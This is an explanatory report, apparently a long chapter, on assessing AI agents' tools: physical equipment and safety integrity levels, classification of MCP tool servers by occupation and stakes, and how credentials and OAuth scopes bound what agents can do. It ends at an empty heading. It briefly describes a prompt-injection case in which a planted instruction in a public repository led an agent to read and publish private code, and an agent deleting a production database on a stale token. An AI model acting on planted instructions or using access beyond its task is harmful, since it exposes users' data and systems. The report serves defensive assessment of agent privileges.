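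That 1.3% counts tools by field, not by whether they control equipment. A tool that tracks parcels belongs to transport but controls no equipment, while a tool that unlocks a front door could fall under another field. Physical tools are also rare enough for small classification errors to distort a count. When people and the model agreed on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action, they agreed on its more specific class 85% of the time. If the model wrongly put 1% of all tools in the physical class, it would add nearly 1,800 to the count.

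### Why software labels fit equipment poorly

An agent with a tool that moves a robot arm to a given position can injure someone standing in the way. Under MCP's definitions, the tool isn't read-only, but it arguably isn't destructive either, since it deletes and overwrites nothing. It is also safe to repeat, because a second identical call leaves the arm where it is. The action would even count as reversible in the sense used for planning if the arm can return to its starting position, although returning it doesn't undo an injury.

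The possible injury depends partly on the energy of the moving part, which is

*E* = ½*mv*²,

where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. Suppose the moving part of the arm has an effective mass of 20 kilograms. At 0.25 metres per second, the limit that international standards set for an industrial robot while someone programs it by hand at close range, its energy is about 0.6 joules. At 2 metres per second, it is 40 joules, or 64 times as much. The agent would use the same tool in both cases and change only one number.

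The danger from a robot arm depends on more than its energy. A slow arm can crush a hand against a wall, and a sharp tool can cut with little force. A fast arm in a locked cage may be safe as long as the door switch cuts the power when someone enters. If a technician overrides the switch for an afternoon, the danger rises sharply, even though the agent's tools and credentials haven't changed.

Human approval is also harder to arrange for a robot's movements than for an email or a payment. A person can check a planned route before the robot starts, but cannot approve every correction it makes each second while moving. By the time an approval request appears, the robot's arm may have reached someone nearby. Protection has to come from equipment that reacts automatically, such as a light beam that stops the arm when someone crosses it.

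Stopping equipment can itself be dangerous. A robot arm can usually hold its position, but a drone that cuts its motors falls on whatever is below. If a chemical reactor overheats, the safe response may be to turn off the heater but keep the cooling pump running. An assessor therefore needs to know what happens when the equipment stops, and whether the stop still works if the agent or its network connection fails.

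### Safety integrity levels

Industrial safety engineers grade how reliable such protection must be. Under the international standard IEC 61508, they assign a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4 to a safety function, such as "turn off the heater if the reactor exceeds 180 °C". The level applies only to that function, so it would be a mistake to call a whole factory or robot "SIL 2".

For functions needed no more than once a year, the levels correspond to these average chances of failure when the function is needed.

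| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

Functions that operate more often, such as a light beam that workers cross every few minutes, have limits on dangerous failures per hour instead. Each level also requires suitable design and testing methods, because a programming mistake is present in every copy and doesn't cause random failures the way wear in a switch does.

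To choose a level, engineers compare how often the dangerous situation would arise with how often they can tolerate the accident. If *D* is the expected number of dangerous situations a year, *T* the tolerable number of accidents a year, and *q* the chance that other, independent protection fails, the safety function may fail with a probability of at most

*T* / (*D* × *q*).

Suppose a reactor would overheat once in ten years, so *D* is 0.1, and its owner can tolerate an explosion once in 20,000 years, so *T* is 0.00005. With no other protection, *q* is 1, and the automatic shutdown may fail at most one time in 2,000, which requires SIL 3. If the reactor also has a relief valve that fails one time in 100, the shutdown may fail at most one time in 20, and SIL 1 is enough.

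Suppose an agent takes over the heater and its mistakes cause overheating once a year. An explosion would be no worse than before, but the shutdown would have to be ten times as reliable. This raises the requirement from SIL 1 to SIL 2 with the relief valve, and from SIL 3 to SIL 4 without it. Plant designers usually try to avoid SIL 4 by changing the process itself.

Engineers who lack good figures can use a risk graph, a chart that leads to a level through a series of questions. The questions cover how severe the injury could be, how often people are in the danger area, whether they could get out of the way, and how likely the dangerous situation is. An assessor could ask a robot's owner the same questions before weighting its integration. The answers would distinguish a small arm in a locked cage from a heavy one beside a packing table, even if both ran the same software.

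The method also keeps the danger separate from the protection against it. A high SIL means that one of a machine's safety functions must provide a lot of protection, not that the machine is safe. An entry for the reactor could record that the heater needs a SIL 2 shutdown, that the plant has one, and that the agent can't alter it. If the plant later disconnects the shutdown for repairs, the owner can see from the entry that the agent shouldn't control the heater during that time. The owner couldn't see this from a single low weight for "reactor with safety system".

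The probabilities are less useful for agents. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from years of records, but there are few comparable records of how often an agent sends a dangerous command, and replacing the underlying model could make the existing ones obsolete. The formula also assumes that the dangerous situation and the failure of the protection are independent, but an attacker who controls an agent may be able to cause both.

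In 2017, attackers used malware later named Triton to reach the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Each controller had a physical key switch that could block changes to its program, but staff had left the switches in the position that allowed changes. The attackers made a mistake that caused the controllers to shut the plant down. For an agent connected to such a plant, the assessor should record each switch's position along with the agent's permissions.

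## Sorting tool servers by field of work

A researcher with only a public list of tools can't see where each one is used, but can usually tell what kind of work it is for, and this gives a rough idea of the stakes. A wrong entry in a patient's medication list, for example, is usually worse than a wrong entry in a music playlist.

### Three ways to sort a server

The easiest method is to use existing categories. Publishers can tag their projects on GitHub, and people who maintain lists of MCP servers usually group them under headings such as databases, browser automation or finance. Publishers know what their products are for, but they may pick popular tags to attract users. The headings often mix types of software with fields of work, so a server that queries a bank's records could go under "databases" or "finance". Sites also use different headings, which makes it hard to combine their counts.

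Another method is to let software find groups in the servers' descriptions. Stein converted each server's title, description and summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A program then searched the embeddings for dense groups, with settings chosen to produce 40 to 60 groups. A language model named each group after seeing its ten most common terms and five of its descriptions. The groups included trading, online shops, weather and music. This method can reveal uses that nobody thought to list, but about a quarter of the servers didn't fit any group. The groups can also change whenever a researcher adds servers or adjusts the settings, which makes them poorly suited to comparisons between years.

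The third method is to match tools to O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks they involve. According to *The Delegation Divide* (2026), O\*NET contains 18,796 task statements for 923 occupations. For example, one task of an acute care nurse is to diagnose conditions that could make a patient deteriorate rapidly. Because many studies of chatbots use the same database, researchers can compare agents' tools with the work people use chatbots for. O\*NET also has survey data on each occupation, including how much its workers' decisions affect others.

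O\*NET describes the jobs of people in the United States, which limits its use for classifying agents' work. Some tools do work that no person did before, such as registering one agent with another. About half of the downloads that Stein could locate were outside the United States, where the same job title may cover different tasks. Stein used the O\*NET mapping for the main results and checked them against the groups derived from descriptions.

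### How one tool gets its field and occupation

A language model can't read all 18,796 tasks in one request, so Stein arranged them in a tree. Software first grouped similar tasks into 400 clusters of 12 to 142 tasks each. It then placed each cluster in one of 12 broad fields, choosing the field whose name was closest in meaning to the cluster's tasks.

To classify a tool, the model answers three questions in turn. One of the tools on asher-mcp, the server that reads a user's bank accounts, shows the user's investments. Its path would probably look like this:

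1. From the 12 fields, the model chooses business management, finance and customer service.
2. From about 33 clusters in that field, it chooses financial analysis and investment portfolio management.
3. From the 46 tasks in that cluster, it chooses "Evaluate investment performance and risk".

The model has evaluated only about 90 options. Stein then uses O\*NET's links between tasks and occupations, so this tool would count towards financial analysts or a similar occupation.

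The last match is poor, because the tool only displays investments and doesn't evaluate them. But Stein instructed the model to pick the single best task and didn't let it answer that none fits. All but two of the 177,436 tools therefore received a field, although some fit only loosely.

The model also can't change an earlier answer. Suppose a tool tells an online shop's customers where their parcels are. If the model first chooses transport and logistics, its later options won't include the customer service tasks, even if one of them describes the tool perfectly.

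### Software dominates, especially in downloads

The table compares Stein's results with conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, from early 2025.

| Field | Share of published tools | Share of server downloads | Share of Claude.ai use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and IT | 67% | 90% | 52% |
| Business, finance and customer service | 18% | 5% | 11% |
| Research and technical analysis | 5% | 3% | 6% |
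| Art, culture and religion | 3% | Under 1% | 15% |
| Education, HR and training | 1% | Under 1% | 8% |
| The other seven fields | 5% | 1% | 6% |

Developers have published many tools for business and finance, but people download them much less often than software tools. This may be partly because download figures are biased towards developers. Software made up a smaller share of uses than of downloads, about 80%, in the Smithery registry, which also counts servers that users don't have to install.

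The 90% figure also depends on a few popular servers. On NPM, the top 13 servers (about 1% of the total) account for 79.3% of downloads, so an error on one of them could change the figure considerably.

"Software and IT" also partly describes the tools themselves rather than the work people do with them. A browser tool can book a flight, file a tax return or test a website, but its description mostly covers clicking and typing, so the model is likely to classify it as software. When Stein weights individual tools by downloads, software accounts for 94%, and tools for unconstrained environments account for 45%. At least 39% of downloads (94 + 45 − 100) therefore involved tools that Stein's method counts as software but that people could use for many other kinds of work.

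A server's field can also obscure some of its tools. Stein assigns each server the most common field among its tools, which works for the 84% of servers whose tools all belong to one field. Among the rest, a server with eight programming tools and one tool for paying invoices would count as software.

### What the agreement figures support

Stein's human raters also chose among the 12 fields. They agreed with the model 78% of the time for servers (kappa 0.32) and 74% of the time for tools (kappa 0.57).

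It is odd that servers have the higher agreement but the much lower kappa. A dominant category can lower kappa, as it probably did for the payment labels, but software's share is nearly the same among servers and tools. If raters chose fields at random in the proportions Stein found for servers, they would agree about 50% of the time. Agreement of 78% should then give a kappa of

(0.78 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.56.

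The lower figure has at least two possible explanations. The sample may have contained an unusually large share of software servers, or the two numbers may describe different comparisons. Stein's main text describes 0.32 as the agreement among the people, but the appendix describes it as agreement with the model. If the main text is right, people often disagreed with one another about what a server was for.

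The figures are good enough to support the conclusion that most public tools are for software. People disagreed with the model on 26% of tools. Even if the model had wrongly placed half of these in software, software's share would fall only from 67% to 54%.

The agreement figures are very weak evidence of the model's accuracy in small fields. Stein counted 1,642 healthcare tools, just under 1% of the total, so a random sample of 100 tools would contain about one. The model could be wrong about most healthcare tools without changing the agreement figures much.

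The later steps of the classification are also less reliable than the first. At the lower levels, the two language models Stein compared agreed less than 70% of the time. Many tools can do several tasks, and many O\*NET tasks are very specific. Stein therefore reports results mainly by field, but the stakes assigned to a tool depend on its occupation, which comes from the last step.

### Stakes taken from a survey of workers

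O\*NET's survey includes a question about the results that a worker's decisions usually have on other people, or on the employer's image, reputation or finances. The answers run from 1 to 5. O\*NET OnLine's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* gives the formula for converting an average rating to a score from 0 to 100:

*S* = (*O* − *L*) / (*H* − *L*) × 100,

where *O* is the average rating and *L* and *H* are the lowest and highest possible ratings. An average of 3 becomes 50, and an average of 4 becomes 75. Stein uses these as cut-offs, so an occupation below 50 has low stakes, one from 50 to 75 has medium stakes, and one above 75 has high stakes. A tool takes the stakes of the occupation it supports.

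Stein found that most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance is an exception, with more action tools for high-stakes occupations than expected from the overall pattern.

Many tools would probably have fallen in the medium-stakes band even if developers had picked occupations at random, so that result is less informative than it seems. Singulariki's *Impact of Decisions on Co-workers or Company Results*, a page on an unofficial site that displays O\*NET data, gives an average rating of 3.78 across 894 occupations. That converts to about 70, which puts the average occupation in the medium band.

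The stakes would differ if they were based on the preceding question in the same questionnaire, O\*NET's *Work Context*. That question is about how serious a mistake the worker could make that would be hard to correct. It is closer to what an assessor wants to know because it takes account of reversibility. According to Singulariki's *Consequence of Error*, its average score is only 3.03, or about 51 on the longer scale. With the same cut-offs, many occupations would move from medium to low stakes.

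In a note to the chart of occupations, Stein calls the absolute scores "meaningless and imprecise", which is a reason to be cautious about cut-offs that depend on them. Saying that one occupation has higher stakes than another is safer than saying that either has high stakes.

#### The medical image tool

Suppose a hospital connects an agent to a tool that sharpens X-rays, and the classification matches the tool to radiologists. The tool then gets a score that reflects all of a radiologist's decisions, including diagnoses, although it can only process images. Stein acknowledges that tools in high-stakes occupations usually support less consequential parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

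The inherited score is probably too high for this tool, but the image processing can still cause harm. If sharpening the X-ray hides a small fracture, a doctor may send the patient home. An assessor would want to know whether the doctor also sees the original, which depends on the hospital's procedures, not on the occupation.

The proxy can also make stakes look too low. One of Stein's examples of a low-stakes action tool is canvas-mcp, a server that can grade students in bulk. A wrong final grade could lose a student a university place, and one faulty call could affect a whole class. Similarly, a tool that runs any command might be rated medium-stakes because it falls under systems administration, even when its owner installs it on a hospital's server.

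#### Why the fitted curve explains so little

Stein plotted the number of action tools for each occupation against the occupation's stakes and fitted a curve. Its *R*² is about 0.03, so it explains about 3% of the variation in tool numbers between occupations. A statistical test suggests that the relationship isn't pure chance (*p* = 0.015), but an occupation's stakes barely help predict how many tools it has. The curve is therefore weak evidence for any claim that developers generally avoid high-stakes work or seek it out.

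The chart also omits occupations without any tools. If developers had stayed away from some dangerous jobs entirely, the curve wouldn't show it.

The 3% doesn't measure how accurate the stakes scores are, because even perfect scores could give the same result if developers chose what to build for other reasons, such as how easily software could do the work. Testing the scores would require comparing them with other evidence, such as expert ratings of individual tools or records of actual harm.

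One improvement would be to assess each task separately. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) presents risk scenarios for 2,078 computer-based tasks in 209 job roles. An assessor could then assign higher stakes to diagnosing a patient than to preparing an image for the same doctor. But the benefit would depend on matching each tool to the right task, which is the least reliable part of Stein's classification.

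### Cohere's stricter test

In September 2026, the AI company Cohere published a dataset that uses O\*NET differently. *Automation's Early Footprint* covers 696,291 tools, almost four times as many as Stein had, on 123,069 servers, collected from seven public directories in May.

For each tool, Cohere found the most similar O\*NET task and asked a language model whether the tool could carry it out. A tool failed if it only gave information to a worker or handled one step of a process that a person still coordinated. The tool that shows a user's investments, for example, would fail for the first reason. Only 2.6% of the tools, or about 18,000, passed because they could perform a recorded task from end to end. More than a thousand of these matched the same graphic design task, using software to generate new images.

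Most of the other tools are not useless or unrelated to jobs. Cohere grouped the unmatched tools by similarity and found 1,136 categories that described some kind of work. In 693 of these, the tools do a smaller piece of work than an O\*NET task describes. Another 411 categories combine several tasks, as with tools that collect, organise and analyse meeting transcripts. Only 35 describe work with no plausible counterpart in O\*NET, such as choosing an AI system's voice. (These figures add up to slightly more than the total, so there may be some overlap.)

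The 2.6% therefore understates how much work an agent could do with the tools together. Suppose a bookkeeper's task requires finding an invoice, checking it against an order and recording the payment. Three tools that each handle one step could all fail Cohere's test, but an agent that used all three could complete the task.

Cohere calls 2.6% a minimum because its dataset leaves out companies' private tools. Including them would increase the number of tools that can complete a task, but it would also increase the total, so the share would rise only if private tools passed the test more often than public ones. Cohere thinks private tools are more likely to handle the back-office work that O\*NET describes, which suggests they would. The language model could also have passed some tools by mistake. Cohere had people check a sample of 120 categories of unmatched tools, but its post reports no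 similar check of the test behind the 2.6%.

#### Occupations with no tools

Cohere found no tools for 419 of the 923 occupations. This is less surprising given how many jobs involve little computer work. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) kept only tasks that people do on a computer more than once a month, in occupations that mainly involve computers. This left 287 occupations, far fewer than the 504 for which Cohere found tools.

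Agents may still affect an occupation that has no tools in the dataset. The dataset might have no tools for restaurant cooks, for example, but a restaurant's agent could use an ordinary browser to order the wrong ingredients. Cohere's figure shows where developers have built tools for a recorded task, and it doesn't measure where an agent could cause trouble.

### Why the studies reach different results

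Stein classifies each tool by the kind of work it is closest to, while Cohere checks whether the tool could do a particular task without help. A tool that opens a proposed code change counts as software in Stein's census but would probably fail Cohere's test, because reading the change is only one step in reviewing it. This difference explains why Cohere matched tools to only 1,380 tasks, while Stein's smaller collection covered 2,060.

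Other researchers have used O\*NET to ask different questions. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) matches each task to any server whose tools might help with it, provided their descriptions are similar enough, so one server can count towards many tasks. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, compared O\*NET tasks with 887,568 skills, which are instruction files that people write to tell an agent how to do a job.

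| Study | Question | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Stein | Which task is closest to this tool? | The kind of work the tool is probably for |
| Cohere | Can this tool carry out its closest task? | Someone has built a tool for the whole task |
| *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* | Which servers might help with this task? | An agent may find relevant tools |
| Lee and colleagues | Which tasks resemble people's instructions to agents? | Someone has prepared an agent for similar work |

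Skills could help sort browser and computer tools, whose descriptions rarely identify a field. A skill for submitting expense claims through a browser shows that the agent is doing office work. Stein suggests monitoring skills for this reason. But someone who publishes a skill may never use it, and Lee and colleagues note that most contributors are technically sophisticated early adopters.

Cohere's test can also misrepresent an agent's reach. A tool that deletes a database may fail the test because deletion is only one step in a database administrator's work, but one call could erase every customer record. A tool that writes a complete first draft of a brochure might pass, although its mistakes would usually be easy to fix. An assessor who removed the tools that failed would leave out some of the most dangerous ones.

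### Field of work crossed with privilege

These studies do not replace checking what a tool is allowed to do. The grid below combines three fields with three levels of privilege.

| Field | Read | Change | Administer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and IT | Look up a programming manual | Delete a live database | Create a new administrator |
| Finance | Show an account balance | Send a bank transfer | Raise an employee's payment limit |
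| Healthcare | Open a patient's full file | Brighten a copy of an X-ray | Give a receptionist access to all patient files |

An assessor who records only a tool's field of work will put showing a balance and sending a transfer in the same category, finance. Recording only the privilege has a similar problem, because looking up a manual and opening a patient's file both count as reading. Within healthcare, reading a patient's full file could also do more harm than changing a copy of an X-ray.

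Separate totals for fields and privileges don't show how many tools fall into each combination of the two. In Stein's census, 67% of published tools are for software and 36% are action tools, so software action tools could make up anywhere from 3% to 36% of all tools. The totals also don't show whether the 31,882 tools for business and finance mostly display account information or mostly move money. Stein labelled every tool by both field and privilege, so a researcher with the dataset could count the tools in each combination.

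A browser tool could belong in any row, depending on which accounts its user is logged in to. If she is logged in only to a programming forum, the tool belongs under software. If she also logs in to her bank and the hospital where she works, it may be able to transfer money and open patient files.

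## The credentials an agent is actually given

A browser tool's reach depends on which accounts its user is logged in to, and the reach of most other tools likewise depends on their credentials. When an agent sends a request to a bank or a code repository, the service usually can't tell that it came from an agent. It checks the credential sent with the request and allows whatever that credential permits. An assessor who knows only an agent's tools can list actions it might try, but has to know its credentials to tell which would succeed.

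### Passwords, keys, service accounts and tokens

Agents mostly use four kinds of credential: passwords, API keys, service accounts and OAuth tokens. An API key is a fixed string of characters that a program sends with each request. A service account belongs to software instead of a person. OAuth is a standard that lets a program use someone's account without learning the password.

| Credential | What the agent can usually do with it | When it stops working |
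|---|---|---|
| Password | Everything its owner can do | When someone changes it |
| Static API key | Whatever the provider attached to the key, often the whole account | When someone revokes it |
| Service account | Whatever an administrator has allowed the account to do | When an administrator disables it |
| OAuth token | Only the operations in its scopes, for the user who approved them | After a set time, often about an hour, unless the software can renew it |

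Suppose a woman wants an agent to read her calendar. With OAuth, the agent software sends her to the calendar provider's website, where she logs in and sees what access the software is requesting. If she agrees, the provider issues a token whose scopes might allow reading events but not changing them. The provider checks those scopes whenever the agent uses the token.

Expiry protects her less than it seems to, because many providers also issue a refresh token, which lets the software get new access tokens without asking her again. A thief who steals an access token may have only an hour to use it, but the agent's own access continues. *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) reports that most providers withdraw an app's access only after six months without use, a limit that an agent checking the calendar every morning would never reach.

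A token's reach also depends on its owner. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that a token can never do more than the person who created it. If an ordinary employee creates a token with the scope for administering an organisation, the token gives no administrative access. But if the company later makes her an owner of the organisation, the same token should gain that access without any change to its settings.

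A service account causes a different problem when several agents share it. Suppose one agent reads sales figures, another updates prices and a third deletes old orders. The shared account needs all three permissions, so the agent that only reads sales figures could also delete orders. OWASP's *Privilege Escalation via Scope Creep* lists shared accounts as a warning sign, along with tokens that never expire and permissions that nobody reviews.

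### Where four limits overlap

A credential is only one of the limits on an agent. Let *T* be the set of actions its tool offers, *C* the actions its credential allows, *A* those the agent software permits, and *S* those the target system accepts. Each action is a pair, such as "send mail" and "to colleagues". The effective permission through that tool is the overlap of the four sets:

*E* = *T* ∩ *C* ∩ *A* ∩ *S*.

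Suppose a company's mail tool can read, send and delete messages and set up automatic forwarding. The agent's credential allows all of these except deletion. It also allows editing contacts, but the tool has no function for that. The owner has blocked forwarding in the agent software, and the company's mail system rejects any message from the agent to an outside address. The agent can therefore only read mail and write to colleagues.

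According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, users of the company's apps can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". Only "block" removes an action from *A*, because an action that needs approval is still possible.

The formula covers a single route, and many agents have several. If the mail agent also has a browser that is logged in to the same mailbox, it can delete messages there. An assessor should work out the overlap for each route and then combine the results:

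*E* = ∪ᵢ (*Tᵢ* ∩ *Cᵢ* ∩ *Aᵢ* ∩ *Sᵢ*).

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* similarly defines an agent's effective authority as every operation on every resource that the agent can bring about, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach. This includes a key left in a file the agent can open, even if no one meant the agent to use it.

### One GitHub server and two tokens

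GitHub offers two kinds of personal access token. Users can limit fine-grained tokens to chosen repositories (collections of code) and permissions. Classic tokens have broader scopes and cover every repository the token's owner can access, including their employer's.

Suppose a programmer has 30 private repositories, including one for a website and one for payroll software. She wants an agent to summarise the website's open issues (the bug reports and requests people have posted).

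1. She creates a fine-grained token, selects only the website repository, and grants permission to read issues. She sets it to expire in 30 days, although GitHub also allows tokens that never expire.
2. She gives the token to GitHub's MCP server. In a January announcement, GitHub (2026) explains that the server shows all its tools to holders of fine-grained tokens and leaves GitHub's own systems to enforce the limits. The agent therefore sees tools for editing files and merging changes.
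3. The agent asks for the website's issues, and GitHub returns them.
4. If the agent tries to edit a file, GitHub refuses.

Now suppose she replaces this token with a fine-grained token that covers all 30 repositories and lets the agent edit code, issues and proposed changes. The agent's list of tools stays the same, but far more of its requests succeed.

| What the agent tries | Token for one repository | Token for the whole account |
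|---|---|---|
| List the website's issues | Works | Works |
| Read a stranger's public code | Works | Works |
| Edit a file in the website's code | Refused | Works |
| Read the private payroll code | Refused | Works |
| Merge a change into the payroll code | Refused | Works |

The second row is the same for both because every fine-grained token can read all public repositories on GitHub. Strangers write much of that material, so an agent with the narrower token can still encounter planted instructions.

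*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives figures for a similar case, in which an agent summarises one repository's issues. The task takes two read-only tools, but a classic token with the broad "repo" scope lets the agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. For a programmer with 30 repositories, that is about 1,200 combinations of tool and repository, about 480 of which can change something, when the task needs only two. In a reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A token that could read only the public repository would have prevented this.

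A list of tools can also be misleading, because a more powerful token can produce a shorter list. The server hides any tool that needs a scope the classic token lacks. For instance, if a classic token has only the "repo" scope, the server hides the tool that lists a user's teams, which needs a scope for reading organisations. The same tool stays visible with the fine-grained token for one repository, even if that token can't use it.

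#### Why people choose the broader token

The narrow token works for the first task but may fail for the next. If the programmer then asks the agent to fix the website's code, the agent needs write permission. Fine-grained tokens also can't yet do some things that classic ones can, such as contribute to a public project the user isn't a member of, or work with several organisations at once.

The available scopes are sometimes too broad for a user who wants to limit an agent's access. In its June documentation for the server, GitHub (2026) advises users to grant only the necessary permissions, but the first scope it lists under that advice is "repo". The tool that reads the results of automated jobs and the tool that starts them both need "repo", so a user with a classic token can't use scopes to allow one without the other.

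She can turn on the server's read-only mode, which removes the write tools even if another setting would enable them. This protects her well if the server is the agent's only route to GitHub. But a server that runs on her own computer typically reads its token from the computer's settings or a file, and an agent that can also run commands there might be able to use the token without going through the server. A read-only token would stop the agent from changing anything on GitHub by either route.

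### How MCP clients request and widen scopes

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July revision, gives the protocol's current rules. Authorization is optional, so a server can follow the protocol and still accept calls from anyone. The rules apply mainly to servers that clients reach over the web. Servers on the user's own computer should instead get their credentials from that computer's settings.

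If a web server requires authorization, the process is roughly as follows.

1. The client calls the server without a token. The server refuses and should name the scopes it requires, such as "files:read".
2. The client sends the user to a login page and requests those scopes. If the server didn't name any, the client requests every scope on the server's published list.
3. The user approves, and the client receives a token meant for that server alone.
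4. The agent later tries to save a file. The server refuses and names "files:write" as the missing scope.
5. The client requests a new token with both scopes, the user approves, and the client repeats the call.

Requesting every published scope is safe only if the list is short. Under the specification, the list is meant to contain only the minimum scopes for basic functions, but a developer could publish every scope the server has, and clients would then request them all.

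When the client widens a token, it combines the new scopes with all those it requested before. If *Rₖ* is the set it has requested so far and *N* is the set that the latest call needs, the next request is

*Rₖ*₊₁ = *Rₖ* ∪ *N*.

An agent's set of scopes can only grow, so an agent that needed to delete one file on Monday would still have permission to delete files on Friday. The agent keeps earlier scopes because otherwise it would lose "files:read" when it gained "files:write", and would have to ask the user again for the next file. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that the revision also describes how clients can request refresh tokens, because agents' tasks may run long after the user has left. Each rule is sensible, but together they can leave an agent with a broad token that it can keep renewing.

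One alternative is to make extra permissions temporary. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes a small permanent set, with additions that expire automatically and draw on a limited budget. The agent would see how much of the budget each addition uses and could give up those it no longer needed. The authors say it is an open question how well the proposal would work in practice.

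The protocol also doesn't check whether the user is still present. WorkOS, which sells authentication software, describes a user who approves an administrator's scope and an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database three hours later. The token is still valid, so the call goes ahead. WorkOS has an interest in selling a remedy, but its example follows from the published rules, which cover missing scopes but not whether the user is present.

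Asking the user again may not help much if she approves nearly everything. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. The prompts therefore rarely stopped the agent, though users weren't necessarily careless, since most of the requests may have been reasonable.

Some software makes narrow permissions inconvenient. In February, a user of the coding program Cursor reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026) that adding a scope meant logging out and repeating the whole approval. This is one person's bug report, and Cursor may have fixed the problem since. But such a delay gives users a good reason to approve every scope at the start.

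### What researchers have measured

The best evidence on how servers check credentials comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They found 28,715 possible servers through two search engines for internet-connected devices and sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection, which confirmed 7,973 live servers. In a manual check of 100, only one was not an MCP server.

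| How the server checks callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The 40.55% figure overstates the danger, because most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, that let anyone look up more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

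*Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 380 of 414 servers, or 91.8%, lacked OAuth. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues, which includes servers with static keys, is about 70%. The difference may come from how the researchers chose their servers, because those that anyone can access are easier to audit. In a larger group of 640 servers, *Exposed by Design* also counted 687 tools whose names and descriptions suggested that they let anyone run operating-system commands without a credential.

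OAuth doesn't guarantee a secure boundary either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in every one. Of these, 81 also held separate authority to use another company's service for the user. If such a server gives an agent a read-only token for files, but the server's own credential for the file service allows deletion, the user depends on the server to enforce the narrower limit. An assessor therefore needs to check both credentials.

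Other credentials are in the server's code. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) found published servers that contained working API keys for language models. Anyone who downloads one of these servers could run up charges on the key owner's account. An agent using such a server has a credential that its user never granted and may not know about.

In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) searched the code of 2,562 servers from one online directory for sensitive operations. They found network operations in 1,438 servers (56%), system operations such as starting other programs in 1,237 (48%), file operations in 613 (24%) and memory operations in 25 (1%). Servers on a user's own computer usually run with few restrictions, so these operations often have the full permissions of the user's account.

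The study doesn't show how many servers have too much privilege. A weather server needs the network, so a network operation in its code isn't evidence of excess privilege. Li and colleagues also found more sensitive calls in total among projects with ten or fewer GitHub stars than among more popular ones. But the total may be higher only because there are more of these projects, so it doesn't show whether a typical one is riskier.

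### Permissions requested and permissions needed

Researchers faced the same question with smartphone apps. Early versions of Android required each app to declare its permissions, and users had to accept the whole list to install the app. In *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues compared the permissions that 940 apps declared with the operations in their code. About a third requested permissions they didn't need, though more than half of those requested only one extra. Confusing documentation was one cause, which suggests that many developers were trying to choose correctly.

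The comparison worked because the researchers knew both what each app had requested and what its code used. For MCP servers, which don't have to declare what they need from the user's computer, Li and colleagues knew only what the code used. Even an agent's complete code wouldn't show what access it needs, because that depends on the next task its user gives it.

Li, Tian and Jin studied a closer equivalent, 62 apps from Google's marketplace that use OAuth to reach people's mail, files or calendars. They found that 50 (81%) requested more access than they needed. The apps weren't a random sample, and the researchers inferred what each one needed from its description. The rate is more than twice the one for Android apps, but the two aren't directly comparable. A developer who declared an unused Android permission could remove it, but many of the Google apps had no narrower scope to request.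 For example, an app that finds flight bookings in confirmation emails has to ask for access to all the user's mail.

The two causes of excess need different remedies. If *N* is what a task needs, *M* the smallest available grant that covers it, and *G* what the user actually granted, and if *G* contains everything in *M*, then the excess is

*G* \ *N* = (*G* \ *M*) ∪ (*M* \ *N*),

where the backslash means "without". Users and developers can eliminate the first part by choosing a smaller grant. Only the provider can reduce the second part, as Google did when it added a calendar scope that shows whether someone is free or busy without showing the events.

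*M* isn't always a single grant. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, used the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish to find the smallest grants for thousands of generated tasks. In Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's workplace services, 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks had at least two smallest grants, neither contained in the other, compared with 3.2% for Google. Because the tasks were generated from the structure of the tables, agents in real workplaces may face such choices more or less often.

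One of Xu's examples is reading the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. Either of two scopes is enough for this task. One covers 286 operations in 10 services, including changes to BigQuery data. The other covers 565 operations in 27 services but allows only reading. A company worried about leaks might prefer the first, while one worried about damaged data would prefer the second. The names of permissions don't always help with the choice, either. Microsoft rates two permissions at the same level, and both suffice for the same task, but one reaches 355 endpoints (the addresses at which a program can request an operation) and the other reaches 11.

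Studies of older automated systems suggest that these systems normally have far more permissions than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub jobs had unnecessary permissions, and a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of the permissions they had. The vendor may have a commercial interest in making the problem look large, and some unused permissions are for emergencies. No study described here compares the credentials of a representative group of working agents with what those agents needed.

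### What scopes cannot express

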